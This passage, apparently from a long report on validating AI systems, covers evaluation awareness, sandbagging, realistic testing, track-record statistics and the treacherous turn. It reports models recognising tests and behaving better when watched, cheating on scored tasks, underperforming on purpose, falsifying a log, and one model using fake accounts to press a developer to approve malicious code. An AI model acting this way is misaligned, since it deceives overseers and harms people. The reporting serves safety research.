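This is a sensible experiment, but every measurement in it comes from a task that somebody could eventually check. A trend that holds from an hour to a month may not hold for a year, especially if longer projects involve a different kind of thinking. Redwood Research expects the real results to be much messier than a neat graph. It adds that people can't get a highly accurate answer in philosophy and similar fields just by spending more time, so there may be no better reviewer to compare with. A system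 trained to satisfy human judgement in those fields may reproduce human errors.

If AI systems work 50 times as fast as people, a month-long test could cover about four years of human work, so the length of a project matters less than one might expect. But developers would have to spend many months or even years checking the result, because in some fields reviewing a project takes nearly as long as doing it. Redwood Research thinks behavioural tests could give developers enough information to improve their systems, but it does not promise a high level of assurance. Even this conclusion assumes that other methods have ruled out scheming.

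### Failures that nobody thinks to look for

Validators have to foresee the situations in which failures could occur, as well as recognise failures when they see them. Engineers do this with hazard analysis. In fault tree analysis, they start from an accident and work backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it. In failure mode and effects analysis, they start from each component and ask what would happen if it broke. A pump has a limited number of parts, and engineers have seen most of the ways those parts break.

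*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains that traditional safety cases depend on the claim that engineers have analysed all the hazards. That claim is hard to support for an AI model because developers discover what it can do only after training it. Some weaknesses appeared only when people tested models under realistic conditions. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads.

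Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that a safety case built on tests of dangerous capabilities needs three assumptions:

- The evaluators have considered every relevant way the system could cause harm, including ways that only the system could find.
- A system that fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous activities they stand for.
- The evaluators have brought out everything the system can do.

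The first assumption is least demanding when the danger comes from people misusing the system. The evaluators have to find every route to harm that attackers could find, and they may have an advantage, such as access to a version without safety training. They lose much of that advantage if the developer publishes the model or someone steals it. When the danger comes from the system acting on its own, the evaluators have to be as good as the system at finding routes to harm. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart give the example of a language model also trained on genetic data, which might notice biological threats that no human expert has considered.

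The second assumption can fail in the same way. Suppose evaluators believe that anyone breaking into a certain network must first steal a password, so they test whether the model can steal passwords. If it can't, they conclude that the network is safe. But a model that can find a flaw in the network's software doesn't need a password, and the test didn't measure that skill.

Evaluators have already got the third assumption badly wrong. In one security test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the instances of a common software flaw. Another team then gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them with repeated attempts. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a successful test proves that a model has a capability, but an unsuccessful one is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Developers can sometimes bring out a skill a model hasn't shown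 by training it on examples, but they have no examples of attacks that nobody has invented. An unsuccessful test is even weaker evidence if the model may be underperforming on purpose.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and defend these assumptions, and outside experts to review the defence. They also want development of a high-risk system to stop if its developers can't justify the assumptions. The demand for openness seems right, since a reader can't tell from a list of passed tests what the evaluators failed to consider. But taken literally, the first assumption is stricter than what safety engineers normally require. Nobody can show that they have thought of every way an aircraft might crash. Regulators accept an aircraft when the remaining risk seems small enough, a judgment they base partly on long experience with similar aircraft. Evaluators of a system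 smarter than they are have little basis for saying how large the remaining risk is.

One strong reply is that evaluators can use AI systems to widen the search, as Clymer and colleagues suggest when they list the advantages of a red team. An AI red-teamer can try far more attacks than a person, and it may have some of the same unusual knowledge as the system under test. People can check many of its findings, even if they could never have produced them, by running the proposed attacks on an isolated copy of the network. Evaluators could even have the system under test search for ways around its own restrictions, which would remove the gap in ability between the searcher and the system.

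Evaluators can confirm the attacks that an AI red-teamer finds, but they can't easily confirm that it has found every attack. A weaker model may miss attacks that the system being tested would notice. A copy of the system has the right abilities, but the evaluators would have to trust it to search hard and report everything while they are still trying to find out whether the system can be trusted.

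Evaluators might try to estimate how many routes remain unfound by comparing two searches, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose a human team finds 20 routes and an AI red-teamer finds 30, with 15 on both lists. The AI has found three-quarters of the human team's routes. If its 30 routes are also three-quarters of all routes, there are about 40 in total. The two searches together found 35, so about 5 remain.

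This estimate assumes that the routes on the human list are no easier for the AI system to find than the others. If 10 more routes depend on an idea neither searcher has had, both lists and the estimate of 40 stay the same. Evaluators can make such routes less dangerous by limiting what the system can reach. A system with no network connection can't carry out an attack that needs one, whether or not the attack is on either list. Evaluators then have to show that the system can't get around the limit, and it may know ways to do so that they don't.

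## Systems that recognise tests

A test is useful only if a system behaves during it much as it will in use. Unlike aircraft components on a test bench, AI models often work out that they are being tested.

### What a passed test is worth

Validators can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a pass should reassure them. The simplest version uses odds, here the probability that a system is unsafe divided by the probability that it is safe:

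P(unsafe | pass) / P(safe | pass) = [P(unsafe) / P(safe)] × [P(pass | unsafe) / P(pass | safe)].

The first fraction on the right is the odds before the test. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how often unsafe and safe systems pass. If it is close to 1, a pass barely changes the odds.

Suppose validators think a system has a 25% chance of being unsafe, or odds of 1 to 3, and safe systems pass a certain test 98% of the time. If unsafe systems pass only 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 0.1, and a pass cuts the odds to about 1 to 29, or a probability of about 3%. If unsafe systems pass 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is about 0.97, and a pass lowers the probability only to about 24%. Safe systems pass equally often in both cases, so validators can't interpret a pass without some idea of how often unsafe systems pass.

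Repeating the test helps much more in the first case, where a second pass brings the probability below 1%. In the second case, the probability is still about 20% after ten passes. Even that figure holds only if the passes are independent, and a system that passes one test because it recognises it will probably recognise the next.

A failure can be informative even when a pass is not. In the second case, unsafe systems fail 5% of the time and safe ones 2%, so a single failure raises the probability that the system is unsafe from 25% to about 45%.

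Validators rarely know how often unsafe systems pass. They could train some models to misbehave and count how many the test catches, but they can build only the kinds of unsafe system they already understand. Otherwise they have to rely on indirect evidence about how often models recognise tests and how much this changes their behaviour.

### How often models recognise tests

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures evaluation awareness by asking models about 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models doing real work for users. The model being studied reads each record and answers up to five questions about it, such as whether the exchange seems to have arisen naturally. The record's score is the share of answers that point to a test. The model's result is the chance that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen piece of real work, so guessing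 would give 0.5 and a perfect result would be 1. The twelve models studied got between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors.

These figures depend on which questions the models are asked and which records of real work are used. Using the same questions for every model, as earlier researchers had, lowered some results by up to 0.08, so a poor choice of questions can make a model look less aware than it is. When six models judged records of one another's work for users, all six rated those from Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use.

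A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested unless someone asks. Researchers therefore also check whether models raise the suspicion themselves in the reasoning they write while they work. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

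The 96% figure shows that this model almost always considers the possibility of a test. It doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work, because the model might suspect a test just as often in real use. Checking this requires the same measurement in both settings. Anthropic made such a comparison by translating a model's internal activity into text. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a well-known coding benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive coding, but in under 1% of real conversations.

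Those rates were well above the rates at which the models wrote that they suspected a test, so counts of written suspicion probably understate awareness. These counts can also fall without any change in awareness. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol voiced awareness of an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier GPT-5.5 version. GPT-5.6 Sol may have noticed fewer tests or just mentioned them less often.

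Models can learn to recognise tests without being taught to, and validators should expect the next model to be better at it than the last. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, 2026) examines one stage in the training of o3, an older OpenAI model. This stage came before any safety training, was meant only to make o3 more capable, and didn't train it on alignment tests. Over the stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 reasoned that it was in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because o3 also reasoned more about graders and oversight on tasks where it wrote no more than before. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

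### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers eight experiments on 37 open models, treats detecting a test and changing safety behaviour as separate questions. It argues that safety claims can mislead if they don't specify which one was measured.

Simply comparing runs in which a model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't is a weak way to answer the second question. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which models control simulated robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous runs in which it suspected a test and 39% of the other hazardous runs. Suspicion may have made it more careful, but the most obviously dangerous tasks may also have looked most like tests, and the model might have been more careful with those anyway. In one run, it thought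 that it might be in a test where the right answer was to refuse, then decided that passing probably meant pouring a liquid as instructed, and poured it.

A model's guess about what a test is for may matter more than whether it notices the test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found evidence of this at OpenAI. They compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose had opposite effects.

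This is partly good news, because a test that makes a model look worse than it is won't lead anyone to deploy it by mistake. But other models behave better when they recognise a test, which is more dangerous. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, it cheated in only 7%. The same line had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Still, only the added line differed between the two conditions, so the result is better evidence of cause and effect than the robot comparison.

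Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's wider set of tempting tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30%. But Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary coding task with a flawed scoring system. peralice's interpretation is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 and differs mainly in how it treats tasks that look like traps. If so, someone who saw only the results from the traps would greatly overestimate its honesty.

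Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of some behaviour in tests minus its rate in use. Suppose a model schemes, meaning that it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, in 5% of tests, and its developers claim that it will do so less than 10% of the time in use. If other evidence puts the differential at −20 percentage points, the rate in use is

5% − (−20%) = 25%.

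The model stays within the developers' limit in testing but exceeds it in use. Running more of the same tests would make the estimate of the 5% in testing more precise but give no information about the 25% in use.

Validators who mix realistic tasks into a test suite have to report the results for those tasks separately, because an overall average can hide whether a model behaves differently when a task looks like a test. If half the tasks look like tests, a model that behaves well on all of those and none of the others averages 50%, the same as a model that behaves well half the time on both kinds.

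Some conclusions hold even when the differential is large. A model that does something dangerous in a test is capable of doing it, whether or not it recognised the test. Test results give weaker support to claims about how often a model will do something, and the weakest support to claims that it rarely does something it has reason to hide.

#### The Mythos 5.2 results

Anthropic's recent results show that an improvement can be hard to interpret. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported on a test in which Anthropic placed models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to limit what a program can reach. Mythos 5.2 used files or login details from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic added that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which makes its real-world behaviour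 harder to predict.

Either better training or greater suspicion could explain the whole drop from 39% to 3.1%. Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3%, but it is also often aware of tests, so the comparison doesn't settle the matter. A measure from Anthropic comes closer. Investigators with tools for reading a model's internal activity reviewed records of its audits, and a judge scored each record from 1 to 10 for whether the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of the records, and Opus 5.5 on 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, fairly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The direction matters because 3.1% is probably too low a forecast for real use if awareness made the model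 more careful in most of those records, and too high if it made the model more reckless because nothing seemed to be at stake.

Recklessness of this kind has already affected someone outside a test. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid grounds for thinking so. In reconstructions of the test, it also frequently attacked in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people.

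Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a failure, even if the model thought nothing was real. A safe model should seldom attack people on a flimsy guess that they don't exist, so an attack makes it considerably more likely that the model is unsafe. Newer models have behaved better in this kind of test. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested.

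AISI tested whether models would sabotage safety research. Neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 tried to do so unprompted, but AISI says it can't rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

### Capability tests and deliberate underperformance

In tests of what a model can do, a success proves much more than a failure does, as Barnett and Thiergart argued, but testers still have to check what the model succeeded at. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found and used the answer key. This showed considerable skill, but of a somewhat different kind from what the test was meant to measure.

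A model can fail a capability test for at least three reasons. The model may lack the ability, the testers may not have drawn it out, or the model may have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose validators think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous skill, and a 90% chance that a model with the skill would show it if it tried. A failed test lowers the 50% to about 9%. If there is also a 30% chance that a model with the skill would hold back, the same failure lowers it only to about 27%.

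Schoen and Nitishinskaya found some underperformance of this kind in o3. In one test, the model answered questions after learning that a high score would stop its developers from deploying it. The share of runs with misaligned actions rose from 1.7% late in its capability training to 10.8% in the version that OpenAI released. The researchers also ran the test with the rule reversed, so that a low score would block deployment. As capability training went on, o3 reasoned more and more about being evaluated when a high score would block deployment, but not when a low score would, so it was responding at least partly to the consequences of its score. Most runs showed no underperformance. Because the test stated the incentive openly, the 10.8% does not estimate how often models sandbag in ordinary tests.

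Anthropic says its monitoring of Mythos 5.1, a later model, found no sandbagging. This is some evidence against frequent or obvious cases. Subtle cases are harder to detect, because a deliberately wrong answer can look just like a genuine mistake.

#### Elicitation by further training

Testers try to draw out everything a model can do, a process called elicitation. Better instructions and tools often reveal a skill that the model failed to show at first, as they did in GPT-4 Turbo's security test. But a model that is holding back may keep doing so however well the testers phrase the task.

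Further training is a stronger method. Testers show the model examples of the task with correct answers, or reward it each time it succeeds, and then test it again on new examples. A model that is holding back a skill should improve quickly, because the training only has to change whether it uses the skill, while learning a new skill usually takes much more training. If a model still does badly after a lot of good training, validators have a much better reason to think it can't do the task.

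The method requires correct answers, or at least a reliable way to score attempts. Validators have neither for work beyond their own competence, so the method is least useful for the abilities that worry them most. They can train the model on easier tasks of the same kind, but it may then do its best on those and not on the harder ones. A sharp improvement also doesn't prove that the model was holding back, because the training may have taught it something new. This matters less if validators only want to know how dangerous the model could become if someone trained it. Finally, the argument assumes that training works as well on a model with a reason to hold back as on any other, and validators would need separate evidence for that.

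### Making tests harder to recognise

Many safety tests make little attempt at realism. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) describe questionnaire-style tests, in which a short text tells a model that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it can secretly copy itself, then asks whether it will. In real use, an agent would more likely learn of its replacement from an email about a software update, among chat messages about lunch and a fire safety policy, and nobody would point out the opportunity or offer a choice of two answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answer to the questionnaire is a poor guide to what an agent built on the same model would do. Testers can write much richer scenarios, but these need many convincing details, and a single detail that doesn't fit may reveal that the scenario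 is a test.

Developers can test a new model by replaying real conversations instead of inventing scenarios. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations between users and an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders then counted how often the new model misbehaved. To check whether the replays looked real, the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of ordinary tests as tests, depending on the type of test, but only 5.12% of the replays. It also labelled 5.38% of genuine conversations as tests, so it seems that it couldn't usefully distinguish replays from real use.

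The replays also produced forecasts that OpenAI could check after release. They correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 comparisons where a type of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common, compared with 7 for OpenAI's existing set of deliberately difficult prompts. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real product, which engineers can probably fix.

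Replayed traffic is the most convincing of these remedies for common, moderately harmful behaviour, but it is much weaker for disasters. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a replay of a million. Old conversations also reflect what people asked of an older model. If the new one can run a company's finances, few of the stored requests will involve that kind of work.

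Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent acts on files and networks that have since changed, and testers can't run an unreleased model on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the results of the agent's actions. They showed a judge built on GPT-5.4 a real continuation and a simulated one, and asked it to pick the real one. At first, the judge chose the simulation 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code, past examples and read-only access to network services, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

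That result shows that GPT-5.4 could not tell the difference. A more capable system might, and the testers would have no better judge to check this with. They could ask the new system, as Li and colleagues do, but that works only if it answers honestly, which is part of what the validators are trying to establish. Realism is therefore easiest to confirm when the system being tested is no more capable than the systems already available to judge the test.

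Validators can also hide tests among a system's ordinary tasks. If the system can't tell which tasks are tests, this works even against one that schemes, because it must either misbehave in some of the tests or behave well in use. The method becomes less useful as the system gets better at spotting tests. Suppose a system suspects it is being tested in 99% of tests and 5% of real tasks, and behaves well only when it is suspicious. It will behave well in 99% of tests but only 5% of real tasks. Making tests rarer helps only if it also makes the system less suspicious during them.

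Developers might instead try to train away a model's suspicion that it is being tested, but they might only teach the model to stop mentioning it. In one of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, o3 could falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between late capability training and release, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% of runs to 0.7%, and reasoning about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The researchers don't yet know whether o3 learned to act well for good reasons or just not to write its reasoning down. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to models' internals to deal with test awareness that models don't voice, for example by running tests that alter a model's internal signal of being tested.

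Even a convincing test of catastrophic behaviour has to differ from the real situation, because the test must make the catastrophe impossible. For example, testers can't responsibly give a model control of a real power grid, so they have to use a copy of the grid's control system. A system that can detect the difference may behave well in every test they can safely run.

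## Track record: carrying past reliability over to new versions, tasks and stakes

A track record is attractive as evidence about a system smarter than its validators because they can judge the system by its results, often without understanding how it made its decisions. A passenger who knows nothing about software can tell whether a robotaxi has crashed, and a bank can count the fraudulent payments that a model failed to stop. The results also come from real work, so nobody has to make a test look realistic.

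A track record describes how one version of a system performed on particular tasks with particular stakes. Validators usually have to decide whether to approve a newer version, or harder or more dangerous work, so they need to know how much of the old record still applies.

### When engineers accept a record

Engineers call a component "proven in use" if its past performance can replace some of the evidence they would normally demand about its design. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (Schäbe and Braband, 2015) derives the statistical requirements for such a claim. The component must have worked in an environment similar to the one where it will be used, and it must have stayed the same. Fixing a bug usually makes it a different component. Somebody must also be able to observe and record every failure and each unit's time in use. For its more demanding safety levels, the railway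 standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation and at least two years of experience.

The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in June 1996 because a navigation unit reused from Ariane 4 was exposed to flight conditions that the older rocket had never produced. Engineers had tested the unit less because of its good record on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 had greater horizontal acceleration, which produced a value that the software couldn't convert. The main and back-up computers both crashed, and the autopilot processed their error messages as flight data. Even a perfect record over all 116 Ariane 4 missions would not have revealed the fault, because that rocket's flight path never triggered it.

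A record can also go out of date even if the system stays the same. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents between 1985 and 1987. One fault appeared only if an operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds, and operators needed practice to type that fast. Part of the machine's early record therefore came from operators too slow to trigger the fault. Users of an AI model also get better at using it, and may ask it for things nobody was asking for when its record began.

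Failure logs also need to record how a system failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether a car's planned move is safe. The monitor can fail by blocking a safe move or by allowing a dangerous one. If the log doesn't distinguish between these failures, assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to use the data cautiously. When the monitor blocks a move, engineers have to work out what would have happened otherwise, usually by simulation.

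### Conservative Bayesian inference

Validators also need a way to combine a track record with their prior beliefs. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people could defend one, and the choice of prior strongly affects the answer when the record contains few or no failures. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial belief about the failure rate.

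Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a system fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, and wants to show that it fails on at most 1 in 1,000. The assessor hasn't said how the 80% is spread among the lower failure rates, or the other 20% among the higher ones, so the method uses the spread that gives the least confidence after a clean record. It puts the whole 80% at exactly 1 in 10,000, because a system with a lower rate would be even more likely to produce a clean record. It puts the 20% just above 1 in 1,000, because a system there misses the target but is more likely to produce a clean record than a worse system.

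Call the rate in the assessor's belief ε, the confidence in it θ and the target p. After n demands without a failure, the assessor can have confidence

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

that the system meets the target. In the example, 1,000 clean demands raise this from 80% to about 91%. Reaching 95% takes about 1,730, compared with 3,000 under the 3/p bound. The saving comes entirely from the assessor's initial belief.

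Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply the method to cars. They calculate that an assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles of driving, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

A single death greatly increases the mileage needed. Suppose the more confident assessor wants to show that the car causes less than one death in 243 million miles. By the formula, this takes about 186 million miles without a death. If one death occurs, Zhao and colleagues find that it takes 3.9 billion miles. After a death, the worst prior is one under which a good car would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that the car is not good.

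The method also prevents an assessor from claiming too much. An assessor whose only belief is about a rate of 1 in 10,000 can never use the method to show a rate of 1 in 100,000, no matter how long the record stays clean.

But the initial belief needs its own justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on the fraction of similar systems, checked in the same way, that proved safe over long use. They also suggest relying on simple safety mechanisms that engineers can verify by conventional methods, such as one that stops a car. Validators of a system more capable than any before it have no group of similar systems with long histories, so if they put 80% into the formula, that number may be little more than an opinion.

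### Moving to a new version or place

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to a car with a good record that moves to another city or receives a new version of its software. The assessor also states how confident they are that the new failure rate is no worse than the old one. If they are certain, every old mile counts in full. If they are 99% confident, a car with 69 million clean miles needs about 19 million more under the new conditions. If they are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million more, which is more than twice what the original car needed.

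Having an old record can make the task harder because the assessor was 90% confident that the original car was 100 times safer than people, but thinks only that the new one is probably no worse than the original. An assessor who can justify a direct belief about the new version should use that as well.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) carries reliability evidence over from winter to summer for a car whose software stays the same. The target is at most 1 failure in 1,000 driving scenarios. For each season, the assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% confident that the car is no worse in summer than in winter, because difficult scenarios make up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving.

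The paper reports a confidence of 0.844 that the car meets the target in summer, given 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises this to about 0.899, where it levels off. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The assumptions printed in the paper give slightly lower figures, 0.827 without the winter record and at most 0.847 with it, but confidence still levels off as winter scenarios are added.

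The limit exists because the car could be unsafe in summer in two ways. It may be unsafe in both seasons, which clean winter driving makes less likely. Or it may be unsafe only in summer, and then its winter record would look as good as that of a car that is safe all year. The assessor's 10% chance that summer is worse allows for this second case. Once the winter record has nearly ruled out a car that is unsafe all year, more winter driving adds almost nothing to the assessor's confidence about summer. To become more confident, the assessor has to drive the car in summer or find a better reason to think that the seasons are alike.

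### What the driverless-taxi record supports

Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over its 271 million driverless miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its rate is lower than the human rate in all five places it lists, by amounts ranging from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside study by the American road-safety institute IIHS, supports the same conclusion for an earlier period. It covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police and 81% fewer with injuries. In Austin their crash rate was 4% higher, but the sample there was small. The researchers had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a person would have reported. They could calculate a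 rate only for Waymo, because other companies don't disclose how far their cars drive without a human driver. IIHS considers current data collection inadequate for monitoring a much larger fleet.

Because Waymo kept updating its software, this record is better evidence that its way of developing and updating its cars has worked well overall than that any single component is reliable. An individual update can still introduce a fault, and one did in 2025. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, a release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses. After the change, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove on while its stop arm was still out. Waymo received 12 citations.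 Earlier miles could not have revealed this behaviour because it began with the release, and the crash statistics didn't reveal it because no car hit anyone.

Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025, but its cars continued to pass school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, describes how one car stopped the following January and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reports that NHTSA is now examining whether the fix worked. Most of the reported incidents happened after the installation, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

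Freeways were a new environment for Waymo's cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six incidents in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars passed ramp closure signs and entered construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it made changes. In May, seven cars near San Francisco drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June. Further incidents led California to ban the cars from freeways in November, and Waymo then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The recalls also covered cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

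Despite these failures, Waymo's record on city streets is still very good. The company could also learn from the failures fairly easily, because they were visible, mostly harmless and common enough to investigate. Developers would not have that opportunity with a system whose first serious failure is a catastrophe.

### AI models as moving targets

Developers replace AI models every few months, often after extensive new training. Each new model counts as a different component under the proven-in-use conditions, so it starts without a track record.

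A new version of a model can quickly build its own track record on common failures. If it handles a million tasks a day, it completes 30,000 in under an hour, which is enough to support a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, provided someone can tell which tasks failed. Building a record is much harder when failures are rare or take a long time to appear. If a flaw in a model's building designs takes two years to show, and the developer replaces the model after six months, the model will never have a useful record while it is the current version.

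If a developer argues instead that all its previous models turned out well, each model counts as one trial, however many tasks it completed. Ten good models in a row show, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1 in 4 of the developer's models are bad. Even this assumes that the next model resembles the earlier ones, but developers usually release a new model because it is more capable.

A record of steady improvement doesn't remove the difficulty. Zhao and colleagues point out that some updates can make a system less reliable even when the overall trend is good. A forecast based on the trend can't reflect the effect of the latest update until failures start to appear. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, covertly underperformed on some safety research, although its predecessor had not.

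Developers may also misread a decline in human intervention. Companies testing driverless cars report how often the human safety driver takes over, which usually falls as the cars improve. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating this rate as a measure of safety, partly because people who trust a car more may pay less attention and miss dangers. Similarly, people supervising an AI agent may approve more of its actions because they have stopped checking them carefully.

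New tools change a model's environment, as the move to Ariane 5 changed the navigation unit's. Suppose a model has summarised a company's accounts for a year without a serious error, and the company now wants it to pay suppliers. Assessors could compare the two seasons by counting difficult driving scenarios, but nobody has a similar measure for summaries and payments. Suppose the validators are 60% confident that the model met its reliability goal in the old job, and only 40% confident that it will be no worse in the new one. If they can assert nothing else, conservative Bayesian inference gives them no confidence in the new job, however long the record. The model might be reliable at the new job only if it was unreliable at the old one, and their beliefs don't rule this out.

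Higher stakes also require a lower failure rate. If a wrong payment does a thousand times as much harm as a wrong summary, the model must fail at payments one-thousandth as often as at summaries to keep the expected harm per task the same. By the 3/p bound, the validators need a thousand times as many tasks without a failure.

### The treacherous turn

The failures described so far were mistakes, which a system makes whether or not they benefit it. A scheming system could avoid failing for as long as a failure would get it corrected or shut down. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described this danger as a treacherous turn, in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak, then turns against its operators once it is strong enough to succeed. He imagined people concluding from their experience with driverless vehicles and other machines that smarter systems are safer.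 That conclusion would fit everything they had seen, but because of it they would trust a system that later turned against them.

This is a stronger objection than evaluation awareness. Even a system certain it is in real use may behave well because misbehaviour would not succeed yet, so neither making tests more realistic nor replacing them with a record of real work helps.

The worst prior in Zhao and colleagues' model gives some probability to a similar case, a car that is almost perfect under the old conditions and slightly too dangerous under the new ones. Clean miles under the old conditions never count against this possibility. A very long clean record can even make it more likely, because a car that was merely good would probably have failed by then. For the assessor who is 80% confident that the new conditions are no worse, extending the old record beyond a certain point increases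 the miles the car needs under the new ones. The same statistical problem would arise if the cars were scheming.

One reply is that a system would have to learn to misbehave only when it could succeed, and would probably be bad at this at first. If a model misjudged its chances once in 100,000 tasks, then at a million tasks a day it would make about ten failed attempts daily, and its operators would have a good chance of noticing some of them. Weaker models might also show the tendency before they could hide it, and a model's written reasoning or internal activity might reveal that it was waiting for an opportunity.

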